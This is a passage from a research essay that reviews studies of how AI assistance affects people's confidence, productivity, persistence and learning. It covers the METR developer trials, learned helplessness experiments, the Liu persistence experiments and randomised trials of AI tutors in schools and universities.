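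Other experiments show the same gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims. They had low confidence throughout when they had no help, but when they could read retrieved passages or an LLM's explanation, they became fairly confident in their judgments, including the wrong ones.

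In the first of two studies in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people worked through 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They got 13 right on average, compared with about 9.5 in a large earlier sample without AI, but believed they had got 16.5 right. They had predicted about 16 before they started, so they learned almost nothing about their performance from doing the problems.

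Participants seem to have overestimated their scores partly because they overestimated the model. They guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved about 18 of the problems, but it averaged 13.65. In short descriptions of how they had used it, 59% indicated that they had trusted it heavily, often pasting in the question and taking the answer. Anyone who does that and overrates the model will also overrate their own score. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated themselves slightly more, though the correlation was only about 0.2.

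The second study had its own comparison group and offered money for accurate estimates.

| Group | Problems solved (of 20) | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Aalto University announced the research under the headline that using AI makes people overestimate their cognitive performance. The second study doesn't support that causal claim, because people without AI overestimated themselves just as much. People with an LLM solved more problems, but both groups were similarly poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.61 without AI and 0.62 with it.

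This is still a problem for oversight, because a supervisor has to pick out the wrong answers. People in these experiments could barely do so, even though they had just worked through every question with the model.

### Experienced developers and their own speed

Few of the people in these experiments were experts in what they were judging. The best-known evidence on experts is about a different judgment, how much time AI saves them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it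 had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The trial was small, and the data are consistent with a slowdown of between 2% and 39%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis, reproduces the 19% slowdown and also shows that the developers spent 24% more hours in total when they used AI, which is a different summary of the same data. Both figures are far from the 20% time saving the developers believed in.

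The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6 both with and without AI. But the developers misjudged the difference AI made, which is harder to learn from experience because a developer who fixes a bug with AI never finds out how long the same bug would have taken without it.

The developers may have judged their speed by how easy the work felt. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, and screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and a larger share waiting, idle or reviewing the AI's output. An hour of lighter work may feel like less than an hour. Becker and colleagues considered whether developers had knowingly traded speed for ease, and found the evidence unclear. The trial also couldn't show whether developers mistook ease for speed.

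People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the METR trial, where experienced developers working in large, old projects overestimated the benefit, with an earlier trial in which freelance programmers built a small, self-contained program with GitHub Copilot. The freelancers finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. Both groups may have guessed that AI helps by a moderate amount, although its actual effect differed between the two settings.

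The METR trial also does not prove that polished code fools experts. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and three-quarters said they read every line it wrote. If they had let more faults through, they should have spent longer fixing their work after colleagues reviewed it. *Counting the Bandages* puts the difference at about five minutes per task, with an interval that just includes zero. The developers may have checked the code carefully but misjudged how long their work took.

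The slowdown itself is out of date. When METR repeated the experiment with tools from late 2025, developers who returned from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without it. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company that pushed hard for AI use, estimates that the tools raised each developer's output by about 50%.

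It is less clear whether developers have become better judges of the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 12% where developers had predicted a large benefit, and by 6% overall. Developers therefore seem to have had some idea which tasks AI would speed up, even if they could not predict by how much.

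In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) ran in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suspects that these answers are too high. It examined seven respondents who claimed gains of tenfold or more, found public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have learned from METR's earlier results to distrust the feeling of speed, or they may have overcorrected. Deciding between these explanations would require measuring the same people's actual output.

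These studies don't settle whether experts are immune to fluent but wrong output. The illusory truth experiments suggest that knowledge protects people when they use it, and the METR developers appeared to use theirs to judge the code. But they had no comparable way to check their impression of how fast they were working. Expertise probably helps most with judgments that experts have had years of feedback on, and developers get much more feedback on whether code runs than on how long it would have taken to write another way.

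### When ease is a good guide

Relying on ease is often sensible. People mostly hear true statements, and a claim that many people repeat independently is more likely to be right than an unfamiliar one. Clear writing also used to be evidence that its author understood the subject, since someone who doesn't understand when to use Spearman's correlation will usually struggle to explain it clearly.

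How much a reader should learn from clear prose depends on how much more often correct work reads well than incorrect work does:

odds of being correct, given that it reads well = prior odds × P(reads well | correct) / P(reads well | wrong)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of a class's solutions are correct, and that 80% of the correct ones read well but only 40% of the wrong ones do. The ratio of 80% to 40% is 2, and a solution that reads well has about an 82% chance of being correct. One that reads badly has about a 44% chance, so the marker can find errors sooner by checking those solutions first.

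Now suppose an LLM also gets 70% right, but 98% of its correct solutions and 95% of its wrong ones read well. The ratio is close to 1, so a solution that reads well has a 71% chance of being correct, barely above the 70% the marker would have assumed before reading it. The model also hardly ever writes badly, so she loses the warning that bad writing used to give.

None of this makes the LLM less reliable than the students. If a model is right 97% of the time, a reader will usually be right to trust it because of its record, but its style is no reason to trust it and won't help her find the 3% of answers that are wrong. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) adds that instant, fluent answers remove the signs of difficulty that would normally prompt people to check. Training models on human approval can make this worse, because it can make them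 more persuasive without making them more accurate.

Matching a model's wording to its confidence can partly restore the link between wording and accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, then looked only at the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability. In those cases, people's confidence better reflected whether the model's answers were correct. Their own answers didn't improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give people a better one. This matters less for an engineer who can investigate a doubtful change herself.

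People can also learn to interpret ease differently. In 2007, Unkelbach trained participants on statements where the easy-to-read ones were usually false, and told them after each judgment whether they were right. The participants came to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Reviewers of LLM output would need similar feedback to learn that smoothness is weak evidence of correctness. A company could provide it by tracing each fault found later to the change that introduced it and showing that change to the person who approved it.

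## Learned helplessness: the original experiments and the evidence from AI users

Feedback about missed faults helps only a reviewer who still looks for faults. Someone who is used to an LLM may give up on a problem as soon as the LLM is gone, and people might call this "learned helplessness". The term comes from experiments on animals and people who could not stop something unpleasant, and whether it fits AI users depends on the details of those experiments.

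### Shocks with and without control

In 1967, Seligman and Maier wanted to separate the effect of electric shocks from the effect of being unable to stop them. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) describes the design, which used three groups of eight dogs. Each dog in the first group lay strapped in a hammock and could end a shock by pressing a panel with its nose. Each dog in the second group was paired with one in the first and received the same shocks, but its panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks.

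A day later, the experimenters put all the dogs in a box where they could escape shocks by jumping over a barrier. The first and third groups soon learned to jump, but six of the eight dogs that had had no control never escaped. They had received the same shocks as their partners in the first group, so the shocks alone could not explain the difference. Without the third group, the experimenters could not have told whether lack of control had made the second group worse at escaping or control had made the first group better.

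The passive dogs were physically able to jump. Some did so between shocks, and dogs that had sat through repeated shocks often bounded out when someone opened the door at the end. Some also jumped the barrier once, escaped the shock, and then went back to sitting through the shocks. They seemed to have trouble noticing that their actions now had an effect.

Roughly a third of the approximately 150 dogs that the researchers studied after inescapable shocks behaved normally. The passivity disappeared within two days after a single session of shocks, but could last a week after repeated sessions.

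*Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man* (Hiroto and Seligman, 1975) reports four experiments with 96 students. In two of them, students first heard a loud tone. Some could stop it by pressing a button four times, others heard the same tones but had a button that did nothing, and a control group just listened. In the other two, students had to work out which feature of a set of patterns, such as a square border, the experimenter had picked as correct. For one group there was no right answer, and the experimenter said "correct" or "incorrect" on a fixed schedule. Afterwards, students either heard a new tone they could stop by sliding a knob or were given anagrams to solve.

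Students who had lacked control did worse in three of the four experiments. The exception was the experiment in which insoluble problems came before anagrams, but Hiroto and Seligman found the effect when they repeated it with four insoluble problems instead of three. With eight students in each group and a second attempt after a failure, this is thinner evidence than one might expect for such a famous idea. The most interesting result is that students whose button had no effect later solved fewer anagrams, because no hand movement they had learned could have interfered with solving them.

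Students in all the groups said they had tried equally hard. Either they couldn't judge their own effort, or those who had lacked control did badly for some reason other than giving up. The students also knew that both tasks belonged to one experiment, and Hiroto and Seligman did not know whether any helplessness continued outside the laboratory.

### Two revisions of the theory

The original theory could not explain why some people give up on everything after a failure while others give up only on the task they failed. In *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978) extended it by proposing that when people notice their actions make no difference, they look for a cause. The cause they settle on determines how far the helplessness spreads and how long it lasts. It can be internal or external, stable or unstable, and global or specific.

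Suppose a student can't solve a statistics problem without his chatbot. If he thinks "I'm out of practice with correlations", he is blaming an unstable and specific cause, and he should be willing to try again next week. If he thinks "I'm no good at anything with numbers", he is blaming a stable and much broader one, and he may not bother with his economics homework either. Klein, Fencil-Morse and Seligman (1976) had already found, in *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, that depressed students who had failed at insoluble problems did much better on later anagrams when they blamed the problems and not themselves.

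Maier and Seligman's reversal of the theory, on which the brain learns control and not helplessness, came in 2016. The evidence comes from rats that could end shocks to the tail by turning a wheel. Baratta and colleagues describe the mechanism as follows:

1. Long exposure to shocks strongly activates serotonin cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem. This produces the passivity.
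2. If the rat can end the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells.
3. The experience changes the connection between the two regions, so that later shocks trigger the quieting even when the rat has no control.

When researchers silenced that part of the cortex, rats learned to turn the wheel as fast as before but later behaved as if they had never had control. When researchers activated the same area in rats that could not stop the shocks, those rats later escaped normally. In this theory, the passivity is short-lived because the serotonin cells stay oversensitive for only a few days. But adolescent rats that had been able to end shocks were still protected eight weeks later, as adults.

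Most of this research used male rats. Female rats learned to turn the wheel equally well, but this did not protect them, apparently because they learned it as a habit, using a different brain circuit. A commentary, *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, argues that the new findings are not enough to show that animals never learn helplessness; both processes could exist.

If anything similar holds for people at work, new reviewers should have some early experience of objecting to a change and seeing it fixed. This is a long extrapolation from experiments in which rats were shocked, but the experience would be easy to arrange and is sensible for other reasons.

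### Good results without effort

Unlike the dogs, AI users usually get good outcomes. Whether this matters depends on the version of the theory. The original version was about control over outcomes, good or bad, and predicted that "inescapable food" would make animals slower to learn how to get food. In the new version, prolonged bad experience causes passivity, so a pleasant session with a chatbot should not.

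It isn't even clear that AI users lack control, in the sense that nothing they do changes the probability of an outcome. For someone who has an accurate LLM and a fractions problem,

P(correct answer | works hard) ≈ P(correct answer | asks the LLM) ≈ 1

P(correct answer | does neither) ≈ 0

The first line shows that effort has stopped mattering, but the second shows that action still matters, since the user has to ask. In this respect, AI users are most like the dogs in the first group, whose panel always worked and who did not become helpless.

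Some older experiments did give animals or people good outcomes regardless of how they behaved. In 1973, Engberg and colleagues fed one group of pigeons whatever the birds did, and taught another to press a treadle for food. The first group was later slower to start pecking a key that lit up just before food arrived. Critics replied that pigeons peck lit keys almost by reflex, and that the birds given free food may have learned to stand by the food hopper. Welker then required the birds to press a treadle for food, and those that had received free food were again slower to learn. The difference was larger when they had to press three times.

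The evidence on whether unearned praise or reward makes people helpless is mixed. Benson and Kennelly (1975), in *Learned Helplessness*, gave people insoluble problems and told some of them that every answer was right. This group showed no helplessness later, but people who got negative feedback did. Lamb (1982), in *The Use of Verbal and Concrete Positive Reinforcement to Induce Learned Helplessness*, mentions other studies in which unearned praise or reward did produce helplessness. Neither result settles much about chatbots, because being told that a wrong answer is right is quite unlike being given a right answer.

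Research on rewarding effort may be a closer precedent. Eisenberger (1992), in *Learned Industriousness*, proposed that if hard work regularly leads to reward, the feeling of effort itself becomes rewarding, or at least less unpleasant. People should then be more willing to work hard at other things. *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* reports a test of this. People first did a memory task, and some got larger rewards when they put in more effort. They then chose among maths problems they knew would earn them nothing, and those whose effort had been rewarded tended to choose harder ones. The researchers found the same tendency in five online experiments with 1,457 people.

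This suggests a milder worry than helplessness. Someone who gets good answers from an LLM without effort may never learn to dislike effort, but may miss the experiences that make it tolerable. If so, people who have worked alone could differ from people who have used AI because working alone made the first group more persistent.

### Removing the AI after ten minutes

The best-known experiments on persistence and LLMs are by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States through an online platform for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In all three, one group worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and a control group worked without AI. The model already had each problem and its solution, so participants with the sidebar could type "answer?" and copy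 the reply. The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did three more problems alone.

Participants could skip any problem and knew that wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues take skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying. But pay did not depend on right answers either, so anyone who skipped got the same money for less work.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked on fraction problems. On the final three problems, those who had used AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

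The rule for excluding participants was unfair to the AI group. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems or failed an attention check. AI users who were bad at fractions could solve enough problems by asking the AI. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 AI users.

A rough calculation suggests that uneven dropout could explain some or all of the gap. If the AI group had lost the same share of people as the controls, it would have lost about 50, so perhaps 44 weak or careless participants stayed in. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, the rest of the AI group solved about 75%, the same as the controls. If they solved 30%, the rest solved about 65%, and half of the gap remains. The first experiment therefore can't show whether there is an effect or how large it is.

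Liu and colleagues designed a second experiment to avoid this problem. They gave 667 people three easy problems before anyone had AI, and excluded those who solved none, about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions it had already seen, and both groups' sidebars disappeared before the final problems.

The effect was now much smaller. People who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems and the controls 77%, a difference of 0.20 SD. The AI users skipped 10% and the controls 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Skipped problems counted as wrong, so about half of the gap in solving came from skipping and half from wrong answers.

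Practice probably explains part of the difference. The controls had just done 11 problems by hand, and one of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to one of them. Many people in the AI group had let the model solve it the first time. This is the generation effect, and it is weak evidence about motivation. It also isn't deskilling, since adults don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes.

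The third experiment used reading comprehension questions, where a few minutes of practice should matter less. After exclusions, 168 of the 201 participants remained. Those who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the controls answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. Both differences were statistically significant. Skips included answers given in under five seconds, too fast for anyone to have read the text.

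That last result rests on small numbers, however. The AI group skipped about 20 questions in total, and the controls skipped two or three. When the researchers removed the two AI users with the lowest scores as a check, the group's skip rate fell from 8% to 6%. The difference between the groups remained significant, but a few people evidently account for a good deal of it.

Averaging the second and third experiments, with more weight on the larger one, gives a rise in skipping of about 0.17 SD, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.32. So AI use probably makes people a little more likely to give up immediately afterwards. The evidence that they solve fewer problems is stronger. Liu and colleagues only tested people right after they used AI, and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or builds up over months of use.

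### The people who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) said they had mainly used it to get answers.

| Use of the AI | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
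| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Asking for answers may do the damage while asking for hints is harmless, but the experiment can't show this because people chose how to use the AI. Someone who wants to finish quickly will ask for answers while the AI is there and skip problems when it isn't, even if the AI has had no effect on them.

The scores of people who had the AI but did not use it show that this sorting took place. These people practised without help, like the control group, but solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. The AI can't have caused that difference. People who ignore an available assistant are probably more able or more motivated than average, and if so, those who ask it for answers are probably less so.

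Liu and colleagues point out that the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start. This is only weak evidence that the groups were alike, because three one-step fraction problems are a crude measure of ability and an even cruder measure of whether someone will persist with harder ones. The researchers say that the comparison is not necessarily causal, but then write that it shows how reliance on AI harms persistence. To test that claim, they would have to randomly assign some people to an assistant that gives only hints.

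### What surveys add

Unlike a fifteen-minute experiment, a survey can reach people who have used AI for months. In the best-known survey, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in themselves. Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in the UK and also found less critical thinking among those who used AI tools more.

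These results could mean that using AI makes people less willing to think, or that people who are less willing to think use AI more. A worker who finds a type of report tedious, or doubts that she can write it well, has more reason to hand it to an LLM. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in a survey of 300 university students, treated low confidence in one's academic ability as a cause of dependence on AI rather than a result. A survey at a single point in time can't establish which comes first. Task difficulty can also produce the pattern even if neither causes the other, since people tend to trust the AI on easy tasks that need little thought anyway.

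When people report both their AI use and their helplessness in the same questionnaire, the answers can also correlate for reasons unrelated to AI. Some people tick high numbers on every scale, and someone who had a bad week may report both more reliance on AI and more helplessness. Psychologists call this common-method bias. If AI use and helplessness were unrelated, but the same answering habits produced 30% of the variation in each scale, the two scales would still have a correlation of 0.30, which many researchers would report as a finding.

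The Lee survey's finding of less critical thinking is also based on workers' own reports. As the research on fluency showed, work can feel easy for reasons unrelated to how well someone is doing it. And thinking less about a routine email isn't a failure of oversight if the email is fine.

Studies that follow the same people over time and record their actual use of AI would avoid some of these problems. Until such studies are done, the surveys are a reason to run longer experiments, but they are weak evidence that AI makes people helpless or less confident.

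### Helplessness, habit, contrast or good sense

Of the three concepts, learned helplessness fits the Liu experiments least well. The participants got what they wanted whenever they asked, nothing unpleasant happened to them, and most of them went on to try most of the final problems. The original theory requires that people come to expect their efforts to fail, and nobody measured whether the participants had. The engineer whose managers merge code over her objections is a better candidate for the label.

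Habit may explain why people turn to an LLM without thinking, but it explains less about what they do once the LLM is gone. Baratta and colleagues describe habits as responses that are triggered by particular cues and persist even when they no longer bring any benefit. An engineer who automatically pastes every error message into a chatbot has a habit in this sense. It's harder to see how that habit would make someone skip a problem when no chatbot is available.

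Liu and colleagues favour an explanation based on contrast. After a run of instant answers, two minutes on one fraction may feel like a long time. They also suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do. The contrast explanation seems more plausible here, because a ten-minute session is hardly long enough to change what adults believe about their ability to do fractions.

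The least worrying explanation is that participants delegated sensibly. They earned a flat fee, and the researchers had just given half of them a tool that could solve the fractions for them. Those participants could reasonably conclude that doing fractions themselves wasn't worth the effort. They might try much harder when the result matters to them, as with their own tax return.

Most likely, the AI group missed some practice, found unaided work slow by contrast and had no financial reason to keep going. The existing data don't show how much each contributed. Liu and colleagues compared only two groups, with no equivalent of Seligman and Maier's no-shock group of dogs, so they can't tell whether using AI made people give up sooner or working alone made the controls more persistent, as Eisenberger's theory implies it would.

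An experiment to separate these explanations would need four groups in the first stage:

- People who solve the problems alone.
- People who can ask an LLM for answers.
- People who each have a partner in the LLM group and see every answer at the moment the partner gets it, whatever they do themselves.
- People who spend the same time on something unrelated, such as watching a film about birds.

Everyone would then work alone on more fractions and on difficult anagrams, which nobody had practised. Half of each group would earn a bonus for every correct answer. The experimenters would record how long people tried before skipping, ask them how likely they thought they were to solve the next problem, and test them again three days later. At the end, they would let people use the LLM again but charge them for each request.

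| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Missed practice | The solo group does better than the other three on fractions, but no better on anagrams |
| Helplessness | People who saw answers whatever they did give up most, even on anagrams and with a bonus, and a success barely raises their expectations |
| Contrast | Both groups that got instant answers give up sooner than the film group at first, but not three days later |
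| Sensible delegation | The extra skipping disappears when correct answers earn money |
| Habit | People who had asked the LLM keep asking even when the charge is more than the bonus |
| Learned industriousness | The solo group persists longer than the film group, even on anagrams |

Several of these could be true at once, so the experiment needs both kinds of problem and both kinds of pay. Paying 1,200 participants $3.40 each, as Liu and colleagues did in their second experiment, would cost about $4,000 for the first session, before bonuses and platform fees. For a version closer to oversight, the final task could be to check a set of finished solutions with faults in them, and researchers could measure persistence by how long people kept looking before they approved one.

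## Randomised trials with students

The persistence experiments lasted about fifteen minutes, whereas a student may use an LLM for a whole term. Other researchers have let students use AI for longer, or waited days or weeks before testing them without it, and their results seem to conflict. Students who had used AI later knew less than students who hadn't in some trials, and more in others.

To compare the trials, it helps to know what each team randomised. Some teams randomly gave students access to a chatbot or withheld it. Others gave everyone AI and varied how it behaved, for example whether it would reveal an answer. A few assigned whole classes, and many students in them ignored the tool. The timing of the unaided test also matters, since Roediger and Karpicke's rereaders were ahead after five minutes but behind after two days.

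### Access to a chatbot

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports the best-known trial, which involved about a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Over four maths lessons, some classes practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version of GPT-4 that gave hints, and some with only their books and notes. At the end of each lesson, everyone took an exam without help.

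According to Fan's summary of the results, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group during practice but 17% lower on the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher than the control group during practice and about the same on the exam. The tutor seems to have prevented the loss, but despite their much higher practice scores, the pupils who used it showed no sign of having learned more than pupils with a textbook.

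Pupils who had used the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

The two versions differed in accuracy as well as in hints, so the hints may not explain all of the difference in results. Teachers had given the tutor the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. The plain chatbot had to solve the problems itself, and in 2023 it got about half of them wrong. Some pupils may have done badly on the exam because they had studied wrong solutions. Current models rarely fail at school maths, so this part of the harm should now be smaller.

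Barcaui (2025) had 120 students study either with unrestricted use of ChatGPT or by traditional methods, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group scored eleven percentage points lower. A loss after 45 days is more worrying than one on the same day, because retention is closer to what people mean by learning. However, this is one small trial.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. The 211 students, all at Middlebury College in Vermont, had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half were allowed to use any AI, and about 70% of those did. On a short test immediately afterwards, taken without AI, the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher. A week later, they were 3.9 points (0.21 SD) ahead.

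Both figures should be treated with some caution. More students in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules during the immediate test, and the gain drops to 0.15 SD when students who admitted it are excluded. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, but the gain on that test could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Still, there is no sign of a loss, even though nearly a third of the students with access had the AI draft some text for them. The AI group spent slightly less of their time writing and slightly more reading and searching, which may have helped students who knew almost nothing about the topic.

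In another trial, Yizhou Fan (not the Fan quoted above) and colleagues had 117 participants write one essay each. Those who used ChatGPT wrote better essays but did not differ detectably from the others in how much they had learned or could apply to a new problem. Records of their work showed that they checked their own progress less. The researchers called this "metacognitive laziness", though they measured no harm to learning.

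The clearest evidence that people can learn more with less effort comes from *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught five principles of clear professional writing to adults recruited online, most of whom were not students. In one experiment with 2,238 people, some practised by rewriting a cover letter alone, some had an AI tool that rewrote it for them, and some didn't practise. Everyone then revised a new letter without AI.

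People who had practised with AI typed much less and reported less effort, but they wrote better letters than people who had practised alone, by 0.38 SD. The gap was about the same a day later, and by then the people who had practised alone were doing no better than those who hadn't practised. When Lira and colleagues repeated the experiment, a group who only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten learned as much as the people who practised with AI.

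The size of the gain depends on who judges the letters. GPT-4o produced the main scores by rating how well each letter followed the five principles, which the AI tool had been built to apply. When people compared pairs of letters and picked the one more likely to win an interview, they chose the AI group's letters 54% of the time and the solo group's 50% of the time, a small but real difference.

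Losses like the one in Turkey are not typical of the research so far. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 SD (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). The average combines results from ordinary chatbots and purpose-built tutors, so it doesn't predict the result of any particular arrangement. It may also be too high. Fan cites a review of AI in maths education that found substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published.

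### Tutors in ordinary courses

Trials in real courses last longer than laboratory experiments, and students may have to fit the work around other courses and part-time jobs. But researchers control less of what happens, and students who don't open a tool are unlikely to learn much from it.

In autumn 2025, a University of Maryland team led by Jing Liu (not the Liu team that ran the persistence experiments) randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to offer their students an AI study assistant that drew on the course materials. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* reports that the offer lowered final grades by 0.37 SD in comparisons between sections of the same course. Across all the courses, the drop was 0.29 SD, which was not significant at the 5% level. Students in the classes with the assistant also participated much less in online course activities.

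These results are hard to believe as an effect of using the assistant. Only about 15% of the students who had it ever opened it, and about 40% of those did so only once, as Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out. If an offer affects only the people who take it up, then

effect on users = effect of the offer / share who take it up

For Contractor and Reyes's students, this gives 0.28 / 0.70, or 0.40 SD, which is a believable gain from half an hour with a good explainer. For the Maryland students, it gives −0.37 / 0.15, or about −2.5 SD. A loss of that size would take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class, which is an implausibly large effect for asking a chatbot a few questions.

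So either the formula's assumption is wrong here, or the drop in grades is largely due to chance. The official assistant may have made students feel free to use other chatbots, or instructors may have changed how they taught once they had it. Chance is also quite possible because the trial randomised 30 instructors rather than 2,379 students, so a few strict markers in one group could move the average. Final grades are also an imperfect measure of unaided ability. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university's provost told Inside Higher Ed the study had produced no clear findings.

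The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring. The assistant had a mode that guided students towards an answer, but by default it simply gave the answer, and only two instructors had the guiding mode on at the end of the term. About three-quarters of the students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

A month later, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result. Instructors of applied science, technology and maths courses designed their own AI tools, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would get the tools immediately and which would wait a term. They measured learning only with supervised exams on which students could not use AI. They compared each class's scores with those from earlier terms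 of the same course under the same instructor, then compared this change between classes with and without the tools. Scores rose by 0.32 SD more in classes with the tools when the researchers analysed individual students, and by 0.26 SD more when they analysed whole classes.

This is good evidence that AI tools can help in real courses, though the 95% interval for the student-level figure runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the benefit could be anything from trivial to very large. The researchers decided to exclude classes without AI-proof exams only after the trial had begun, but this was sensible, since exams that weren't AI-proof couldn't have measured unaided ability. A more serious problem is that the instructors knew which classes had the tools, and many of the tools offered exam practice. Some of the gain may have come from practice questions that resembled the exam.

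Li and colleagues think the tools worked because instructors know their own students. But most instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before they got an answer, which could also be the reason. The trial was too small to separate the effects of the 33 types of design.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two school years, longer than any other trial. Year groups were randomly assigned to spend their daily remedial maths sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with an AI tutor that gave hints but not answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. Earlier research on Khan Academy without the tutor would have predicted about the same gain, so the extra practice may account for all of it.

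The tutor was one click away, yet pupils messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most of their messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A tutor that refuses to give answers can prevent copying, but it can't make pupils want to discuss the maths.

A related experiment suggests that building the tutor into the exercise helps. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that AI help after a mistake made pupils more likely to get the next attempt right. The evidence of a benefit on a later test was only marginal, and it was most encouraging when the help came within an exercise that pupils could finish only by answering several questions in a row correctly.

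Low use is less of a problem when tutoring is the whole activity. *StudentBench* (2026) describes an experiment in which students preparing for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, had an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI tutors chose what to teach and wrote the practice problems, and their students gained as much as those with human tutors.

| Trial | What the researchers randomised | AI available for | Unaided test | Difference from comparison group |
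|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani, plain chatbot | Classes | Four lessons | Same lesson | 17% lower |
| Bastani, hint-giving tutor | Classes | Four lessons | Same lesson | None detected |
| Barcaui | Students | Study period | 45 days later | 11 points lower |
| Yizhou Fan | Students | One essay | After the essay | None detected |
| Contractor and Reyes | Students | 35 minutes | Same session; a week later | +0.28 SD; +0.21 SD |
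| Lira and colleagues, AI against solo practice | Adults online | A few minutes | Same session; a day later | +0.38 SD; +0.41 SD |
| Jing Liu and colleagues | Instructors | One term | Final grades | −0.37 SD |
| Li and colleagues | Classes | One term | Supervised exams | +0.32 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Year groups | Two school years | District tests each term | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |

The trials differ in whether they could keep the control group from using AI. Contractor and Reyes had staff in the room to prevent it, but in the term-long trials nobody could stop students in the control classes from opening ChatGPT at home. Those trials measure what an official tool adds to whatever students already do, so they can't show how students would have fared without AI.

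### Whether learners can ration help

A 12-week training study in chess clubs bears on whether students who have AI help available can use it sparingly enough to avoid harming their learning (Poulidis et al., 2025). One group got tips from an AI at moments the system chose. The other group got those tips too, but could also ask for help whenever they wanted. The group that could ask for help improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the group that couldn't.

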